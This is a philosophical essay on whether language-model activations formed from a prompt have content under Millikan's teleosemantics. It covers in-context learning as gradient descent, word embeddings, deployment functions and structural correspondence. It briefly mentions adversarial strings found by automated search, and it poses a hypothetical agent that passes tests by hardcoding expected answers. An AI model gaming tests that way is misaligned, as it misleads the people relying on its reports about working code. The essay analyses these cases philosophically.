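Suppose the model reads the same prompt and answers "box F". Perhaps the vectors for "dax" and "wug" were so similar that the linking mechanism mixed them up and formed g(dax, F). The lookup mechanism then did what it should with such a state. The state is true only if the dax is in box F, so it is false. Like the tired bee's dance, it has two conflicting functions. Its producer and the adaptor give it the function of leading to "B", but its form gives it the function of leading to "F". Its content again matches the function it gets from its form.

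The same answer could have come from a correct dax–B state and a faulty lookup, in which case the representation is true and its consumer has failed. To tell the cases apart, a researcher could save the state and patch it into a run with a differently worded question, such as "Which box holds the dax?", on which the lookup is known to be reliable. If the answer is still "F", the fault is probably in the state.

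Two faults can also cancel out. Suppose the linking mechanism forms a dax–F state, the lookup mechanism misfires, and the model answers "B". The model has succeeded by luck, like Kingsbury's umbrella carrier, who stays dry when a pipe bursts. If any route to success counted, this false state would be classed as true. Millikan's rule avoids this because it depends on what has to hold for the consumer to succeed in the Normal way.

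A model can make any of these errors without being damaged. A linking mechanism given two confusingly similar names may just be in unsuitable conditions, like Roloff's coffee machine without coffee. The case is less clear when a model makes the same mistake on a plain prompt with distinct names. Still, the Normal explanation covers only the occasions when the mechanism succeeded, and Millikan's theory does not require those to have been the majority.

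### States that are too irregular to inherit anything

Now suppose a researcher overwrites the activation with random numbers, and by coincidence they exactly match g(dax, F). The model answers "box F", just as it did when it confused the names. But the linking mechanism didn't produce this pattern, and no part of the Normal explanation applies to it. The pattern therefore has no derived function and no content, so the wrong answer does not come from a false representation.

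Many people will object that the two runs are identical from that point on. The case is a small-scale version of the accidental double of a living person. Millikan replies to that example that a thing's present structure is only a sign that it has functions, just as litmus turning red is a sign of acidity but not what acidity consists in. She adds that this sign never misleads in the actual world. That is fair for hearts but less reassuring for activations, because researchers routinely overwrite them and can build a pattern to any specification. A pattern built deliberately might get a function from the researchers' intentions, but it has none on the inheritance view alone.

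Most real cases fall between a clean prompt and random numbers. For example, attackers can use automated search to find strings of odd characters that make a model misbehave. Suppose one of these strings causes the linking mechanism to form a dax–F state. If attention moves information between positions in the usual way and only the input is strange, the case resembles that of addictive drugs as Roloff treats it, and the state is a false representation. But if the string works by pushing the activations far outside the range in which the mechanism has ever linked anything, even the most proximate Normal explanation fails, and the case is closer to that of random numbers.

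As with the badly executed dance, the word "approximates" doesn't set a precise boundary. The definition in *In Defense of Proper Functions* is vague in the same way, since it requires that the producer normally achieves its effect by making "an item like A", where A is the product in question. A dax–F state resembles a dax–B state in format but not in value, and the definition doesn't specify how much likeness is enough. Millikan would not try to fix this, since in *Biofunctions* she advises describing the clear cases, exploring how other cases can depart from them, and going no further.

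The advice works better in biology than here. Few biologists need to know whether a very clumsy dance still counts as a dance, but people who study language models particularly want to understand bizarre failures, which are the cases the definition leaves open. Someone might also stretch "approximates" after the fact to get the answer they want. Writing down the Normal explanation before looking at the strange cases could reduce that risk. But the vagueness affects only whether a state has content. Once a state counts as a product of the linking mechanism, its truth condition is as definite as any other state's.

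### Mallory on word embeddings

*Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, by the philosopher Fintan Mallory, applies Millikan's theory in detail to another kind of network state: word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for words. The paper analyses one algorithm for producing them. Mallory's talk on the same project at Umeå University discussed Word2vec, which Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013. Word2vec is much simpler than a current language model because it has no attention heads and developers do not fine-tune it.

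Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains how it works. A small network learns to predict missing words from the surrounding text. After training, researchers take the weights between the network's input and its middle layer and use them as the words' vectors. Words with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. Grindrod also cites a result by Levy and Goldberg, who showed that one version of the algorithm implicitly compresses a table of how strongly each word w is associated with each context c. The measure of association is pointwise mutual information:

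PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ]

It is positive when the word and the context occur together more often than chance would predict.

This fits Mallory's conclusion that the descriptive content of an embedding consists of facts about the contexts in which the word appears. Mallory also classifies embeddings as pushmi-pullyu representations, which Millikan's *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) defines as representations that both describe how things are and direct what to do about it. A bee's dance is one example, and the dax–B state could be another, because it represents where the dax is and also guides the lookup. Mallory also argues that embeddings meet Millikan's conditions for iconic representation, because transforming one embedding into another corresponds to transforming what they represent. Similarly, in the schematic circuit, changing g(dax, B) into g(dax, F) changes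 the dax's represented location from one box to the other.

But Word2vec's embeddings don't have the problem of missing history that in-context states do. A Word2vec embedding is a set of weights that training adjusted over many examples, so it has a history of its own. If "dax" never appeared in the training text, Word2vec has no vector for it. A transformer also has fixed vectors for its tokens, which *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls static embeddings, but its layers turn them into contextualised embeddings that represent a word as the present text uses it. The paper examines how far the static embedding determines the contextualised one. For "dax", the static embedding can't contribute much, since nothing in the static vectors encodes that the dax is in box B.

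The contents differ too. An embedding for "dog" is about how people use "dog" in general, whereas the dax–B state is about one pairing in one prompt. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that models have serious difficulty meeting teleosemantics' requirement of a selection history, and concludes that the activations of pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together. But the training text contains no useful statistics about the dax and box B. Nor can the state represent only what usually follows sentences of this form, because the state changes depending on whether the dax is in B or F, while those general statistics stay the same. Its content must include something particular to this prompt, even if that turns out to be a fact about the prompt's words.

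### Other applications of Millikan to language models

Most other work that applies Millikan to language models is not about in-context states. Grindrod applies her theory to the text that models produce, arguing that the words in it are meaningful because they belong to an existing language. Grindrod doubts that the models themselves are sources of mental content, so this account is partly an alternative to looking for content in their activations. It works better for "box" than for "dax", which the user has only just introduced. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* uses "proper function" for what designers intend a whole model to do, which is to give true and relevant answers.

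Coelho Mollo and Millière come closest to the inheritance view, though they do not put it in terms of derived functions. They argue that selection can favour states that track features of the world because the tasks a model performs have success conditions beyond language, and they include tasks "provided in context". However, a task that first appears in a user's prompt cannot have influenced the weights. One way to fill this gap is the inheritance view, on which similar tasks in the training text gave the mechanisms their functions and the states formed for the new task inherit those functions.

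### Whether inherited content comes too cheaply

The argument may assign content to too many states. Prediction error shaped all of a model's weights, so one could treat the whole model as a single producer whose function is to form whatever activations help it predict the next token. Every activation would then be its product, formed in the usual way, and the model would perform its further function of predicting better by means of these activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the residual stream has 4,096 numbers at each position after each of 32 layers, or more than two million numbers for the dax prompt. It would be absurd if every one of them had content simply because training produced the model.

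The same argument would apply to bodies. Every organ helps an animal to reproduce, but nobody stops at saying that all organs share that function. Millikan observes that most traits have a series of functions, some more immediate than others. She accepts that her heart has the function of helping her to wiggle her toes, but only because it supplies all her organs with oxygen and nutrients. To identify the heart's particular function, we have to look at how it helped animals to reproduce. Millikan requires functions to be described in the most general terms that still explain how the thing performs them. This rules out "whatever helps prediction", which applies to every part of a model but doesn't explain how any part works.

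Two hypothetical models show why this matters. One has the linking mechanism described above, and the other finds the last place where the name occurred and copies whatever came after it. Both answer the dax prompt correctly. The first mechanism succeeded in training by linking things to their places, so its state represents that the dax is in box B. The second succeeded because text repeats itself, so its state represents at most that "is in box B" came after "dax". The prompt "Box B contains the dax. Box F contains the wug. Where is the dax?" would separate the models, because the copying model would find "Box F" after the first "dax" and answer incorrectly. Describing both mechanisms as producing whatever helps prediction would miss this difference.

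A state can also have a function without having a content. Suppose one activation takes the same value on every prompt and serves only to keep other numbers within a workable range. Training may well have favoured it because it helps prediction. But since its value never varies, no mapping rule can pair different values with different situations, and no consumer's success depends on such a pairing. When a pattern of activations does have a content, its parts need not have contents of the same kind. Mallory likewise distinguishes the content of an embedding from the contents of its features.

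These replies make inherited content harder to attribute than the objection supposes. Anyone who attributes content to the dax–B state has to identify a producer and a consumer and explain how they succeeded together in the past. Nobody can yet do this for most activations, and for some there may be no such explanation. A model might handle sentences about boxes through thousands of special cases with no general rule, like Millikan's adding machine that looks up every sum in a chart. If so, the model would have no relational function of linking names to places, and the dax–B state could not inherit one. A model that handles invented names could still be relying on a chart of sentence patterns, though not on a chart of names.

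## The view that learning within the prompt creates functions of its own

On the inheritance view, the prompt supplies only an adaptor, and any function the resulting state has comes from training. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model sometimes learns a task while it reads the prompt, and that this learning can give functions to the states involved. An in-context state would then have a short history of its own, so it would not need to inherit a function from training.

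### Three versions of the proposal

The argument changed between the first preprint of *The Vector Grounding Problem* in April 2023 and its publication in February 2026. The preprint concentrates on few-shot prompts, which contain a few worked examples of a task. It cites an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave models colour terms paired with points in RGB space, where three numbers specify the amounts of red, green and blue, and then asked for the point matching another term, such as "cyan". Since the right answer depends on what colour cyan is, Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the prompt sets a standard of success beyond predicting the next word. They add that this is genuine learning, even though the weights stay fixed, because researchers had shown in-context learning to be equivalent in its effects to gradient descent. They accept that functions acquired this way vanish with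 the context and are therefore quite unlike those in the human case.

The preprint doesn't extend this to every few-shot prompt. SayCan, a robot system, prompts a language model with examples of instructions broken into steps, such as finding an apple and then picking it up. These steps are goals, which the robot meets by changing the world, whereas a factual statement is supposed to fit the world as it is. The examples therefore set no standard of accuracy. The preprint suggests only that prompts without examples might be enough in limited domains such as games, where the rules determine what is correct.

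A 2025 revision restates the argument in terms of meta-learning, or learning to learn. Training is the outer loop, which adjusts the weights over widely varied text. The inner loop is the forward pass, a single run of the input through the layers, which uses those weights to solve the task in the prompt. Given some examples, the model may work out the task, construct an internal objective for it and optimise that objective from layer to layer. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that this process should select activation patterns that make a successful output more likely.

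That is a stronger claim than the preprint's. An answer key determines which of a pupil's answers are correct, but matching the key doesn't explain why the pupil gave them. A prompt could likewise set a standard of success without any selection taking place. Selection would also explain why the activations are there, as a theory of selected functions requires.

The published version includes the example of a new game whose rules the prompt states in full. In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, a paper on what a system's representations reveal about its abilities, Wu (2026) reports that Coelho Mollo and Millière present this as a possibility that requires further study of the model's mechanisms. In-context learning has always been the more tentative part of their case. When they summarised the published paper in a blog post, they defended fine-tuning and text prediction as sources of functions but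 left out in-context learning.

### How attention can carry out a step of gradient descent

The technical support comes mainly from von Oswald and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*. Their prompts consist of number pairs that follow an unknown linear rule, y = Wx. To find the rule by ordinary gradient descent, one would start with a guess W₀ and measure its error on the N pairs:

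L(W) = (1/2N) Σ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

One step with learning rate η then changes the guess by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ

Von Oswald and colleagues showed how to set the weights of an attention layer so that it has the same effect. They used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the operation that turns attention scores into shares adding up to one. The layer never changes its own weights. It replaces each yⱼ in the prompt with yⱼ − ΔWxⱼ, which subtracts the part of the answer that the improved rule would account for. If the initial guess is zero, the prediction for a new input x′ takes a simple form, which *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) also uses. With 1/N absorbed into η,

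ŷ = η Σ yᵢxᵢᵀx′

Suppose the prompt pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, and asks what goes with 3. The rule is y = 2x, so the answer is 6. Let η be 0.1. The first layer moves the guess for the slope from 0 to 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1, which predicts 3 for the new input. It also reduces the two answers in the prompt from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2, the amounts that a guess of 1 leaves unexplained. The second layer uses these remainders to add 0.1 × (1×1 + 2×2) = 0.5, which brings the guess to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5. Each layer halves the remaining error, so the third brings the prediction to 5.25.

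Attention can make the first prediction in another way. It scores each example by multiplying its input by the new one, which gives 3 and 6. It then uses these scores to weight the answers: 0.1 × (3×2 + 6×4) = 3. This gives the same prediction without calculating the number 1, the improved guess at the rule.

### Whether trained language models learn this way

The construction shows that attention can imitate gradient descent, but not whether training leads models to do so. Training does lead a very simple model to do this. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that on linear regression data, a single layer of linear attention reaches its lowest possible training loss by implementing one step of gradient descent. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* reports that gated recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a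 time, learn the same algorithm, so it is not specific to attention.

These networks learned to solve regression problems, whereas a language model learns from all kinds of text. Wu therefore treats the work of von Oswald and colleagues as evidence about particular models and tasks, not as a general explanation of in-context learning.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, offer a result about transformer blocks with ordinary MLPs. They prove that running a block with a context is mathematically equivalent to running it without the context after a small change to the MLP's weights. The idea is easy to see in simplified form. Let a be the attention output for a token without the context, a′ the output with it, and W the weights that the MLP applies first. Define

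ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Then (W + ΔW)a = Wa′, so applying the altered weights to the old input gives the same result as applying the old weights to the new input.

This equivalence doesn't by itself show that the model has learned anything. Almost any change to an input can be rewritten as a change to the weights, and a context of random words would also produce a ΔW. The successive changes would support the philosophical argument only if they improved the model's performance on the task and occurred because they improve it. Dherin and colleagues think their mechanism may help explain in-context learning, but they say that how in-context learning works is still largely unknown.

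There is also evidence that learning from context differs from learning through weight changes. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues tested whether models generalize by applying a compact rule or by comparing new cases with the examples, and found different tendencies for the two sources of information. This doesn't rule out gradient descent within the prompt, since the inner learner could have biases of its own, but it is evidence against treating the two kinds of learning as interchangeable.

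Another account treats the prompt as evidence about which of the model's existing concepts applies. The forum post *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* describes a version by Bigelow and colleagues, in which evidence adds up on a scale of log-odds:

log [P(A | prompt) / P(B | prompt)] = log [P(A) / P(B)] + Σ log [P(eᵢ | A) / P(eᵢ | B)]

Here A and B are concepts and each eᵢ is an example. Suppose B starts out 64 times as probable as A, but every example is four times as likely under A as under B. Three examples make the two concepts equally probable, and three more make A 64 times as probable as B. The probability of A rises from under 2% to over 98% in six examples, with most of the change in the middle. A sudden improvement during a prompt therefore doesn't prove that the model has constructed anything new.

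The dax prompt contains no worked examples. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) argues that theoretical work has concentrated on learning from labelled examples, which is only one part of a much wider range of adaptation that models acquire through meta-learning, from basic language abilities to the flexible use of new information. Reading about the dax falls within this range, so it can count as part of an inner loop even if no gradient descent takes place. But "inner loop" in this broad sense means only that training has produced a system that adapts to its input. The claim that the system selects some of its states because they succeed needs separate support.

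### What varies, what lasts and what feeds back

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) takes from Nicholas Shea three processes that can give rise to functions: natural selection, contribution to a system's own persistence, and learning from feedback. On this approach, an outcome of some behaviour counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the disposition to behave that way. The paper looks for such a history in training. The regression example is a good place to look for one within the prompt because we can follow every number in it.

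The example does contain feedback. The prompt supplies the correct answers for 1 and 2, and the second layer responds to the errors left by the first guess before the model gives any output. The lack of feedback on the model's answer for 3 is no objection, because a rat's synapses can also get their functions from past feedings and then operate in a situation where no reward follows. A single layer is a less convincing case. It starts from zero, so its "errors" are just the answers in the prompt, and it combines them without having tested any guess that the model had formed.

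Variation is harder to find. The guesses 1, 1.5 and 1.75 are successive stages of one estimate and don't compete with one another. Training also lacks rivals, since gradient descent adjusts a single set of weights. If selection needs actual rivals, there is reason to doubt that either training or the inner loop is selection. But anyone who accepts training as selection can't reject the inner loop for lacking rivals.

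The most serious difficulty concerns retention, because information stays available to the model whether or not it has been useful. Each layer adds to the residual stream, and its contribution stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Attention can likewise go back to any earlier position in the context, so an irrelevant remark about the weather normally stays available for as long as a helpful example does. When attention combines the answers directly, as in the second calculation above, the model never forms the guess at the rule as a separate state, so there is no such state to retain. The remainders 1 and 2 do exist as states, but the second layer uses them because they come next in the computation, and it would use them even if the first step had made matters worse.

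An experiment on larger models suggests that in-context states can form whether or not they are useful. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) gave models random walks through an unfamiliar set of states, placing the walk either in an instruction or at the start of the model's own reply. Representations of the set's layout formed about equally well in both formats, but the models struggled to use them in one. If a representation forms just as readily where the model can do little with it, its success in that prompt probably doesn't explain why it formed.

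Most activations in a single prompt may not qualify for persistence functions, even though these functions don't require copying. The members of a population must affect one another's chances of persisting, a condition that excludes rocks on a beach. A useful vector at one position doesn't make a useless vector at another position any less likely to last until the end of the prompt.

Ordinary attention makes tokens compete for influence, because the softmax makes the weights add up to one, so more weight for one token means less for the others. But this is not the missing kind of competition, because attention assigns the weights before the information has had any effect on the output. A high weight is more like being picked for a team than like keeping one's place by playing well. The linear attention used in the cleanest demonstrations of gradient descent has no softmax, so it lacks even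 this kind of competition.

The account based on evidence does better on rivalry. If the probabilities of the concepts add up to one, a concept can gain probability only if others lose it. But a concept gains because it fits the examples, even if the model has never acted on it, whereas the rat's synapse survived because of what it caused. It would be plausible to count fitting an example as a small success in prediction if the model actually used each concept to predict the examples and then dropped the concepts that failed. Even then, the model would be selecting among concepts it already had, which doesn't explain how a state of a new type gets a function.

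### Rules learned from examples and rules stated outright

Wu describes an imaginary learner that comes much closer to selection. It has to discover which devices belong to a category. Each device may have a trigger, a gate, a shield and a charge. The learner starts with six candidate rules, keeps every rule that agrees with the labelled devices it has seen, and discards the rest. The table shows how the rules classify two devices.

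| Candidate rule | Device with gate, shield and charge | Device with trigger and gate |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger and charge | Out | Out |
| Trigger or gate, and charge | In | Out |
| Trigger and no shield | Out | In |
| Trigger or gate, and no shield | Out | In |
| Charge and no shield | Out | Out |
| At least two of trigger, gate and charge | In | In |

If the labels put the first device in the category and the second outside it, only the rule "trigger or gate, and charge" survives. This learner has variants and feedback, and it retains a rule because that rule classified the devices correctly. Garson and Papineau could reasonably say that the surviving rule has acquired the function of classifying these devices correctly. If a language model worked like this while reading labelled examples, Coelho Mollo and Millière's proposal would have the kind of mechanism it needs.

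Some systems built around language models work roughly like this. Wu discusses one approach to ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few inputs with their correct outputs and must produce the output for a new input. The system generates candidate programs, checks them against the examples and runs a successful one on the new input. Wu points out that the credit belongs to the whole procedure, which includes search, selection and an interpreter as well as the model. Functions should be attributed to the whole procedure too, because the selection acts on programs and takes place largely outside any single forward pass.

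Wu then imagines a second system, which can install any of the six rules when someone states it but can't work out a rule from labelled devices. Wu proves that the ability to install a stated rule doesn't imply the ability to work one out. Both systems acquire something new, and Wu stresses that following an instruction may take much interpretation and inference. But the second system doesn't have to choose among candidate rules, because the rule it must use has already been stated.

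The new game belongs with the second system. Suppose the prompt says that pieces may move only diagonally. The model can form a state for this rule as soon as it reads the sentence, before anyone has made a move. The rule determines which later moves are legal, so a state that leads to a sideways move can be at fault. But the state hasn't passed any test. Wu is concerned with abilities and stays neutral between theories of content, so this conclusion about functions extends the distinction. If it is correct, the example in the published paper is a weaker case for functions created within the prompt than the colour examples of 2023, which at least give the model some correct answers to learn from. The inheritance view has no special difficulty with the game. Training text contains many stated rules followed by passages that conform to them, and a mechanism for using such statements could pass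 on its function to a state for an entirely new rule.

### When outcomes return to the context

Selection is unlikely to be found within a single forward pass, because the pass ends before the model's answer can have any effect. In a conversation, the model can receive feedback on its answers. Suppose the model says that the dax is in box F, the user replies that this is wrong, and the model then says box B. The user's reply doesn't necessarily eliminate the state that led to the mistake, because the first answer is still in the context and the activations formed while processing it may still be available. The correction works mainly by giving the model another sentence to take into account.

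A better case comes from agents, systems in which a language model acts through tools, such as a program that runs code, and reads the results. An agent might have to connect to a database without knowing the port number. It tries 5432 and gets an error, then tries 5433 and connects. It records 5433 in a file of notes, and when its context fills up, the software discards the log of failed attempts but keeps the notes. The agent has kept one of two variants because it worked. If the agent would have recorded a different number had 5433 failed, the numbers also competed for the same place in the notes. By the standard that Garson and Papineau apply to synapses, the note plausibly has the function of getting the agent connected.

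Only the text of the notes has lasted. Each time the agent reads its notes in a fresh context, the model forms new activations, and those particular activations have not survived any test. One could attribute the function to a larger system that includes both the notes and the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave this open in their blog post, asking whether the content in such systems belongs to the base model, to the temporary state of the whole arrangement or to a tool-using loop that runs over time. The choice matters for a theory of in-context states because, if the function belongs only to the note, the activation must get its own function from elsewhere, most obviously from the trained mechanism that reads notes.

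### How the two views differ, and whether both can hold

The two views disagree about when a state gets its function. On the inheritance view, the state for port 5433 has its function as soon as the model forms it, before the agent has tried the port. A function created within the run can arise only after the number has worked and the agent has kept it for that reason. The inheritance view can therefore explain how the first attempt at a port can rest on a false representation, as the attempt at 5432 did.

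The two views can also disagree about what the function is. Suppose an agent repairing a program finds that it can pass the tests by writing the expected answers directly into the code, and it keeps this trick in its notes because the tests passed. A function created by that selection would be to get the tests to pass, and the trick performs it perfectly. On the other view, the function that the agent's states inherit depends on what training favoured. If training favoured mechanisms because they produced working programs, the states that lead to the trick have the derived function of helping to produce a working program, and they are failing at it. If training rewarded passing tests by any means, the two views agree. The disagreement about addictive drugs has the same structure.

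In more ordinary cases, the functions are likely to coincide. On the meta-learning version of the proposal, training produced the inner loop by exposing the model to many different tasks. If that gives the inner loop the function of learning whatever task a prompt presents, then its products have derived functions too, as Garson and Papineau concede for the products of animals' evolved learning mechanisms. In the regression example, the reduced answers 1 and 2 would inherit the function of helping to predict the right number for 3, whether or not the steps that produced them amount to selection.

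A thing can have functions of both kinds, as Roloff allows for synapses, or of only one. The dax–B state can inherit a function even though nothing in the prompt has selected it. The agent kept its note because the note got the connection to work, so the note could have a function even if training gives none to the model's mechanisms.

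## The view that functions come from users or from present organisation

On the inheritance view, functions come from training, while on Coelho Mollo and Millière's proposal about the prompt, they come from earlier steps of the same run. But someone who asks a chatbot where the dax is wants to know its location, whatever training favoured. Perhaps users' purposes like this one determine what a model's internal states are supposed to do. Other accounts appeal to how the model's states are now organised, or to how well beliefs would explain its behaviour.

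### Deployment functions

A thing's etiological functions are those it has because of its history. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 philosophy conference, proposes to replace them with deployment functions. A system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering them is one of the chatbot's functions, even if its developers trained it only to predict the next token. A component of a system has the function of doing F if it contributes to the system's function by doing F.

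Hurshman objected that engineers can't give functions to the components of a neural network, because they have no beliefs about how those components work. The reply in the abstract uses the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. No Roman could have known this, but the minerals still had the function of forming plates, because that is how they contributed to what the Romans wanted from the concrete.

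The abstract sets three requirements for a theory of functions in AI systems. The theory must distinguish a component that malfunctions from one that merely does something different, allow for misrepresentation, and fit the explanations that researchers want. Functions that come from training meet the first two requirements, so the case against them depends on the third. Researchers who study the insides of models want to predict failures, correct them and build models that serve people better. They therefore judge components by the tasks people now use the model for, which may differ from what training favoured.

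Iwan Williams gives an example in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* where the two standards diverge. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and few people hear about it. A model that has learned only to predict text still answers "Warsaw", which is still the most likely next word. The answer meets the standard of the model's training but misinforms anyone who wanted to know the capital.

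The example also raises a doubt about the third requirement. A researcher can identify failures from the responsible component's present use, but its training history may be a better guide to when they will happen. A researcher who knows that training favoured the component for tracking what people write can predict that it will go wrong wherever most writers do, while one who regards it as a faulty tracker of capitals cannot predict its next error.

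### Whether intentions reach a new state

No designer foresaw the dax, but this need not matter for a model's outputs, because general intentions can cover cases that nobody has considered. In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Samuel Wheeler describes sharing an email account with a son who is also called Samuel. Both get messages from their bank addressed to "SAMUEL". The bank's general intentions about its system are enough for each message to refer to one of them, although nobody at the bank had either man in mind. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give the similar case of a very precise thermometer that shows a temperature no one has thought about.

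Wheeler argues that ChatGPT's sentences can be true or false in the same way, because its designers set out to build a system that gives true answers and succeeded. Wheeler rejects Steffen Koch's proposal that a model's names refer through a chain of uses running back through its training text. Wheeler objects that training treats that text only as data about sequences of words, much as someone might count the occurrences of "and" in philosophy books. Koch's proposal wouldn't explain how "dax" refers to this object anyway, since nobody in the training text used the word for it.

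The concrete example suggests that general purposes can give internal states functions too. If the dax–B state contributes to a right answer by carrying information about where the dax is, then carrying that information is its function. But if the prompt puts the dax in box B and the model forms a dax–F state, that state does not contribute to a right answer, so the definition, taken literally, gives it no function to fail at. A mineral grain that doesn't form a plate can still count as defective because other grains of its type do form plates. The dax–F state, if its type is described finely, is the only member of that type, so it can't count as defective in the same way.

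The obvious remedy is Millikan's idea of a derived function. The linking mechanism has the function, since it usually helps the model answer correctly by forming accurate links, and each state derives its function from the mechanism. The mechanism's own function would come from users' purposes instead of training. Deployment functions are therefore an alternative to training history, but the states would still have to inherit their functions from the mechanism. The Normal explanation would also have to describe how the mechanism contributes now instead of how it succeeded in the past.

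Millikan's theory already covers artefacts. On her account, an intention has the function of bringing about what the person intends, often by getting the person to make something. A newly invented tool therefore has the derived function that its inventor intended for it. Likewise, a chatbot can have the derived function of answering questions because its engineers intended it to answer them. This function depends on the history of the human capacity to form intentions, so the chatbot could have it even if training had conferred no functions.

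But this route may not give functions to the model's activations. Roloff's third condition requires them to come about in a roughly Normal way, and the Normal explanation of how people carry out their intentions would include planning, skill and suitable materials, but probably not links between names and boxes in a neural network. Nor does this route give a model a function for every use people make of it. A deployment function can come from use alone, but this route requires the intention to have produced the item. When someone uses a hammer they didn't make as a doorstop, their intention to hold the door open didn't produce the hammer.

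Lederman and Mahowald object to relying on creators' intentions at all. Suppose Team A builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and Team B builds the same model as a chatbot. They say it would be odd if only Team B's model produced meaningful text. The objection is weaker for internal states. The probability of "box B" in a story also depends on where the story has put the dax, so the dax–B state could contribute to both teams' purposes in the same way.

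Lederman and Mahowald's case against users' intentions is harder to answer. In their example, a computer feeds a model randomly generated prompts, one of which happens to be a sensible request. Nobody has any intention about the reply, but they think it would be just as meaningful as usual. A defender of deployment functions could appeal instead to the designers' purposes for the model, but would then have to decide whose purposes count when designers and users disagree.

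Content of this kind would also not be what Coelho Mollo and Millière call intrinsic meaning, which does not depend on outside interpreters. The dax–B state can have a deployment function even if nobody interprets it or knows it exists, but it would have none if nobody had ever wanted the model for anything.

### When a matching structure counts

On a second family of accounts, content depends partly on structure. A set of internal states corresponds structurally to a set of things if there is a map f from the states to the things that preserves some pattern of relations:

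R(a, b) if and only if S(f(a), f(b))

Here R is a relation between states and S is a relation between things. Williams's main example is place cells in a rat's brain, each most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to excite one another, so connections between cells correspond to distances between places. The idea is attractive for in-context states, including the grid-shaped arrangements discussed below, because a new state could get its content from its position among other states without having been selected for anything.

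But a match by itself proves little. One can pair any ten activations of different sizes with any ten cities at different latitudes, matching the smallest activation to the southernmost city, the next smallest to the next city north, and so on. The order of the activations then matches the order of the cities, even if the model has never processed a word about any of them. Williams therefore requires the system to exploit the match, and divides this requirement into two parts.

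The first condition, causal sensitivity, is that later processing must respond to the relation between the states. If neurons differed in colour, their shades might match some pattern in the world, but nothing in the brain would respond to the shades. The second, success relevance, is that the system must do better at its task because the match is close. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to the distances between its activity patterns, their match with the asteroids doesn't help to explain how the frog catches flies.

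Williams finds some evidence of causal sensitivity in experiments by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. When a model works out the capital of Poland, certain layers add a vector that changes its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The researchers inserted the same vector into runs about other countries and often got the right capital, such as Beijing for China. In many other runs the vector only raised the right city in the model's ranking, and in 37% of cases it had no effect.

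On success relevance, Williams discusses an experiment in which Chen and colleagues altered the activations for city names in two models. Pushing an activation away from the value that a probe associated with the city's real coordinates made the models clearly worse at naming the city's country, while pushing it closer helped only a little. Williams points out that this experiment tested only one candidate match. The models might instead use a match with the statistics of text, in which "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with the name of its capital. A better experiment would improve each match separately and compare the gains in performance.

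Measuring those gains requires a standard of success. Williams takes this standard from the history that reinforced the model's dispositions. The resulting account is therefore partly historical, since structure helps to determine what a state stands for while training determines what counts as using it well. Harding avoids the appeal to history by letting the researcher stipulate the task. The task could also be taken from the model's deployment, but then the account would face the difficulties about whose purposes count.

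### New names and the attribution of beliefs

Lederman and Mahowald begin with a view they call bibliotechnism, which holds that a language model is like a library or a printing press. It has no beliefs or intentions, and any meaning in its output comes from text that people wrote. They show that this view can explain why many new sentences are meaningful. For example, a program that swaps names in existing sentences might produce "Plato was born in 1564". The sentence is false, but it is meaningful because its words and structure come from human writing.

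New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and give facts about them without revealing who they were. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who sat on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have got that reference from anyone's earlier use. In a second case, a model draws a picture out of text characters and names its parts, so even the things named did not exist until the model drew them.

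On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for something. Lederman and Mahowald observe that this requirement is no obstacle if models have intentions, and that interpretationism allows for this. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The hypothesis must make accurate predictions in a wide range of circumstances, and the predictions must be easy to work out. Suppose a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history. If we suppose that the model now believes this, we can easily predict that it will describe Lu as someone who teaches, holds office hours and reads French. An explanation in terms of the weights might be complete, but nobody could use it to make such predictions.

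History plays no part in this test. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, likewise deny that facts about training are enough to rule out beliefs. They argue that an explanation in terms of learning to predict text competes with one in terms of beliefs only if both can't be true, and that a model can predict some text well by reasoning. A teleosemanticist can accept this as a point about evidence and still hold that a history of selection is part of what content is.

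Interpretationism also answers a different question from the one about in-context states, because it attributes beliefs to the whole system. It doesn't require any particular internal state to correspond to a belief, so "The model believes that the dax is in box B" could be true even if no activation is about the dax. When a model wrongly answers "box F", interpretationism doesn't by itself distinguish a false state from a faulty lookup.

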